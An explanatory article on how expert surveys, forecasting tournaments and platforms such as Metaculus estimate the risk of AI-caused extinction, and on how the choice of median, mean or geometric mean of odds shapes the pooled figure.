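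Grace and colleagues reported no geometric mean of odds for these questions. The anonymized answers are public, so an analyst could calculate one, but would first have to decide what to do with the zeros. In a reply to critics, *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, suspects that many people who entered 0% or 1% meant a tiny fraction of a percent. She points out that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. It would matter much more for the geometric mean of odds, which depends on what replaces the zeros.

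### Why the median jumps between 5% and 10%

People tend to answer in round numbers. On the 2023 question about AI advances in general, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, and at least half gave 5% or less. That leaves no more than about 3% of respondents in between, so the median is usually 5% or 10%, depending on whether slightly less or slightly more than half of the group said 10% or more.

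On the question about control, 51.4% of respondents, or about 340 of 661, answered 10% or more. If ten of those who said 10% had said 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%, but the mean would have fallen by less than 0.1 percentage points. A few people's answers can therefore account for the difference between a median of 5% and one of 10%.

The same bunching can keep the median fixed even when the answers change. On the general question about HLMI, the share of people giving at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% in both years.

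### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct from our inability to control AI. Later that month, they made a similar claim in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, citing a survey of more than 700 researchers.

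The survey was the 2022 ESPAI, which 738 people took. The wording in the talk matches the question about control, which only 162 of them answered. Their median was 10%, so at least half gave a chance of 10% or more, but with a group that size the margin of error on that share is about plus or minus eight percentage points. The share giving 10% or more was below half among the 149 people who answered the question about AI advances in general, and 48% among the 559 who answered the question about extremely bad outcomes. "Half" was therefore fair for the control question and slightly too high for the other two. "AI researchers" was less accurate, since only 17% of the people invited took the survey, and the specific questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

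Critics often object that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions. Grace replies that the numbers are small because AI Impacts split respondents at random among different versions of the questions. Each group is therefore an unbiased sample of everyone who took part, and in 2023 at least 95% of respondents answered some version of each type of question. She also considers a worst case for 2023, in which the least worried 5% had left the survey early and the least worried 5% of the remainder had skipped the specific question. The median for the three versions combined would still have been 5%.

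Random assignment prevents bias between the groups, but it doesn't remove the sampling error in a group of 162. The 2023 survey is better evidence on that point because four times as many people answered the question about control. Of those, 51% gave a chance of 10% or more. Across all four questions that year, the share ranged from 38% to 51%.

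## Combining tournament forecasts and estimates from mixed sources

ESPAI respondents answered once, while the 169 XPT participants had four months to argue in teams, write down their reasons and revise their forecasts. Few changed their minds, so an analyst who wants one figure from the tournament still has to combine widely differing forecasts.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward accuracy, so the organizers used "reciprocal scoring" for questions ending after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and scored better when those predictions were accurate.

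One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report the median answers:

| AI extinction by | 88 superforecasters | 29 AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Some forecasters gave answers far from these medians. One superforecaster initially put the risk by 2030 at 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer alone would add 0.25 percentage points to the mean, which is about 2,500 times the group's final median.

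The geometric mean of odds doesn't work well when some forecasts are zero. Seven participants gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of zero, and six of them were superforecasters. The gap between the two groups under this method depends on how the analyst treats those zeros. Each time the replacement value is made ten times smaller, the superforecasters' pooled odds fall by about 15% and the gap widens. Hickman and Jacobs (2023), in *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts*, the manual for the institute's software, replace zeros with the 5th percentile of the nonzero forecasts, so that the replacement isn't itself zero.

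### All participants together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib* makes the anonymized forecasts and the code public, so anyone can combine them differently. Vasco Grilo did this for all 163 people who answered the question about 2100, including specialists in fields other than AI. He converted each forecast into a constant annual risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, dropped the seven zeros and pooled the rest. The last column compounds his results back into a risk for the whole period:

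| Method | Annual risk | Compounded over 78 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.43% |

The annual mean is 22 times the annual geometric mean of odds. The individual forecasts differ by a much larger factor. Excluding forecasts of zero, the 5th percentile corresponds to a risk of about one in a million by 2100, the 95th percentile to 37% and the highest forecast to 92%.

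The 8.9% is higher than the mean of the participants' long-run forecasts. Suppose one person forecasts 92% and another practically zero, so the mean is 46%. Their annual risks are 3.19% and practically zero, which average 1.6%, and compounding that over 78 years gives 72%. Averaging annual risks gives high forecasts more weight because annual risk rises ever more steeply as the long-run risk approaches 100%.

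We can still put limits on the true mean. For the highest forecast, the long-run risk is 29 times the annual risk, and for every other forecast the multiple is larger. The mean of the nonzero long-run forecasts is therefore at least 29 × 0.120%, or 3.5%, and it can't exceed 8.9%. Anywhere in that range, the mean is still several times the median. The conversion doesn't affect the median because it leaves the forecasts in the same order.

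Dropping the seven zeros also raises the geometric mean of odds. The result is 0.43% without them, 0.30% if each zero becomes about one in a million, as under Hickman and Jacobs' rule, and 0.18% if each becomes one in 100 billion, the lowest nonzero forecast.

### Whose forecasts count

The combined forecast of a merged group depends partly on how many people come from each camp. Superforecasters made up 54% of Grilo's group of 163. If all 88 superforecasters gave their group's median of 0.38% and all 29 AI experts gave theirs of 3%, the geometric mean of odds would be 0.64%. With 29 superforecasters and 88 experts giving the same forecasts, it would be 1.8%.

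The size of each group depended partly on who agreed to take part and who stayed. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a prominent concern. Group size is therefore a poor guide to how much weight each group deserves.

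Selecting people by skill changes the result even more. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median risk of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of experts it was 0.24%. Both medians are lower than those of the full groups, and the gap between them shrinks from eightfold to less than threefold. However, the top fifth of experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting one another's forecasts, which may mean that they knew each other's views from earlier discussions.

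### The questions settled so far

Short-range questions test forecasting skill more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming no change, but it was not more accurate than extending the current trend.

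Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate overall, but the experts expected faster change in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

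*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment that Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks at first. By the second year the researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

It would be natural to raise the superforecasters' extinction estimate in response, and a follow-up survey gives an idea of how far. Among those who answered it, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.225% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which rose to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption, which is still six times the superforecasters' figure.

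The accuracy check can't settle who is right about extinction, because the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that will favour the superforecasters, who gave this outcome a 99.62% chance, over the AI experts, who gave it 97%, by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. The check also doesn't help much in choosing a formula. It compared the median with individuals and simple rules, and the mean and the geometric mean of odds can differ most from the median on events too rare to test.

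A later project brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes it in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The worried group put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They expected the answer to even the most informative short-term question to narrow that gap by only about one percentage point by 2030. If the groups get equal weight, the mean is 12.6% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.8%, neither of which is close to either group's view.

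### Metaculus and Samotsvety

People can join a Metaculus question and revise their forecasts for years, so Metaculus has to decide how much old forecasts should count. It bases its community prediction on a weighted median that gives recent forecasts more weight. This median is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast to the highest, reach half of the total weight. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* (2026) also describes the community prediction as a time-weighted aggregate.

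A version of the formula that Metaculus has used gives the nth forecast, counting from the oldest, a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 80 forecasters, the newest eleven have just over half the total weight, so together they can set the median whatever the other 69 predict. A small group of recent forecasters can therefore move this median more easily than an ordinary one.

Suppose five people forecast AGI dates of 2070, 2050, 2040, 2033 and 2030, listed from the oldest forecast to the newest. The ordinary median is 2040, while the weighted median is 2033. Real date questions collect a whole probability distribution from each person, but the weights favour new forecasts in the same way. When opinion is moving towards earlier dates, the community date therefore moves before most people have updated. This is useful if the newcomers are reacting to real news, but misleading if they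 are just a different group of people. ESPAI gives every respondent equal weight, so part of any difference between its dates and those on Metaculus can come from the pooling method. Another part comes from the questions, since forecasting platforms define AGI differently.

Metaculus has also published a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* explains that it gives more weight to forecasters with good records and extremizes the result. The two aggregates can differ greatly for rare disasters. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, reports that one series of questions implied a 12.16% chance of losing more than 95% of the world's population by 2100 under the community prediction, but 3.66% under the Metaculus Prediction. Extremizing away from 50% lowers small probabilities, but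 it's impossible to tell from these two numbers how much of the difference came from extremizing and how much from weighting by skill.

For its AI forecasts, the small forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) removed the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of odds of the rest. This gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. Removing one forecast from each end prevents a single forecast of 0% from making the aggregate 0%, but two such forecasts would still do so. The group also calculated a separate aggregate to reduce concerns about in-group bias.

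In 2024, seven members of Samotsvety estimated the chances of various catastrophes that would kill more than a million people in a year. Where one of them had built a good model, the group used the best model's probability. For risks that called for more subjective judgement, it used the geometric mean of odds. Using the best model makes sense if one person has studied the question much more closely than the others, but any mistakes that person makes will carry over into the final figure.

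### Estimates from different studies

Samotsvety's 25% for AI takeover is 66 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI, but AI could take over without killing everyone. Before pooling estimates from different studies, an analyst has to check that they concern the same event, period and conditions.

Estimates from different sources may refer to different events. XPT superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, more than five times their figure for extinction caused by AI. Dickens was troubled that Metaculus gave only a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100 but much higher chances of a 95% fall in population. A reader answered that the forecasts were compatible, because a catastrophe that kills 95% of people would leave hundreds of millions alive.

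A longer period can only increase the probability of the same event, but the size of the increase depends on when the danger arises. If the superforecasters' 0.38% were spread evenly over 78 years, the risk by 2030 would be 0.039%. Their median for 2030 was 390 times lower. In Karger's later project, the sceptics and the worried group differed 250-fold on extinction by 2100. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group gave 40%.

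Samotsvety's 25% is conditional on no other catastrophe coming first. Some estimates are conditional on AGI arriving by a certain date, and adding that condition in the XPT's follow-up survey more than quadrupled the superforecasters' figure. The unconditional estimate is the conditional estimate multiplied by the probability that the condition holds, plus the probability that the condition fails and the forecast outcome still happens.

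The format in which a study asks for answers can also affect the estimates, and no pooling method can correct for that. In the XPT's companion survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about one in 15 million when they answered in odds.

Hadshar's comparison of published AI estimates shows what happens when an analyst skips these checks. Alongside the two XPT medians, it includes 10% by 2120 from Toby Ord, 5% by 2070 from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, 5.8% by 2070 from the Future Fund, a charitable fund, 5% by 2100 from a 2008 conference survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 1.9% by 2100 from Metaculus and 0.0005% by 2120 from a writer named Fodor. Here are three ways to select from these eight estimates:

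| Estimates pooled | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 4.0% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| The four for 2100 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| The same four and Fodor's | 1.9% | 2.1% | 0.36% |

The first row doesn't estimate a clearly defined risk, because it mixes three end dates and includes Ord's estimate, which covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential. In the second row, the methods nearly agree, mostly because Fodor's estimate is missing. Its date is a poor reason to leave it out, since someone who gives extinction by 2120 a probability of 0.0005% must give extinction by 2100 the same probability or less. With so few sources, including or excluding one can change the result more than the choice of formula does.

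The estimates also overlap. The XPT gave participants a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were 5%. One participant recalled that about an eighth of his group had adapted Carlsmith's model with their own numbers. Pooling Carlsmith's 5% with the XPT medians therefore counts part of Carlsmith's reasoning twice. An analyst can keep only the later source, if its forecasters took the earlier one into account, or combine the related estimates into one before pooling it with the others.

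### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

Carlsmith reached his 5% by breaking the path to catastrophe into stages and multiplying their probabilities. The first four, at 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, give about a 14% chance that AI systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Froolow, collected many people's probabilities for such stages, calculated the range of total risks they implied and summarized it with the geometric mean of odds.

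Critics replied that the headline figure should have been the mean, 9.7%. They treat each total as the risk in a separate world we might be living in. This resembles the case of mutually exclusive models, for which Sevilla also recommends the mean.

The argument is less convincing for a survey, and one defender of the essay pointed out that Froolow's data were closer to opinions than to objective chances. Froolow thought the debate over averages was a distraction, because any single figure leaves out useful information in the full range of results.

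Sevilla also defended the geometric mean of odds, but thought the essay had made a different mistake: it treated people's answers at each stage as independent. Someone who is pessimistic about one stage is often pessimistic about the others. Take two people and two stages. One says 90% for both stages, a total of 81%, and the other says 10% for both, a total of 1%. If we combine the stages as though they were independent, we also get two totals of 9%, which match neither person's view:

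| Totals pooled | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own: 81% and 1% | 41% | 17% |
| Every combination: 81%, 9%, 9% and 1% | 25% | 13% |

Sevilla's remedy is to multiply each person's own stage probabilities first, then pool the totals. In this example the error lowers the result under both methods, so switching to the mean would not have fixed it. The error can grow with more stages. If one person says 90% at each of six stages and the other says 50%, the mean of their own totals is 27%, but mixing their answers across stages reduces it to 12%. The geometric mean of odds of their own totals is also 12%, so in this case the independence error lowers the mean by as much as the disputed switch to the geometric mean of odds would.
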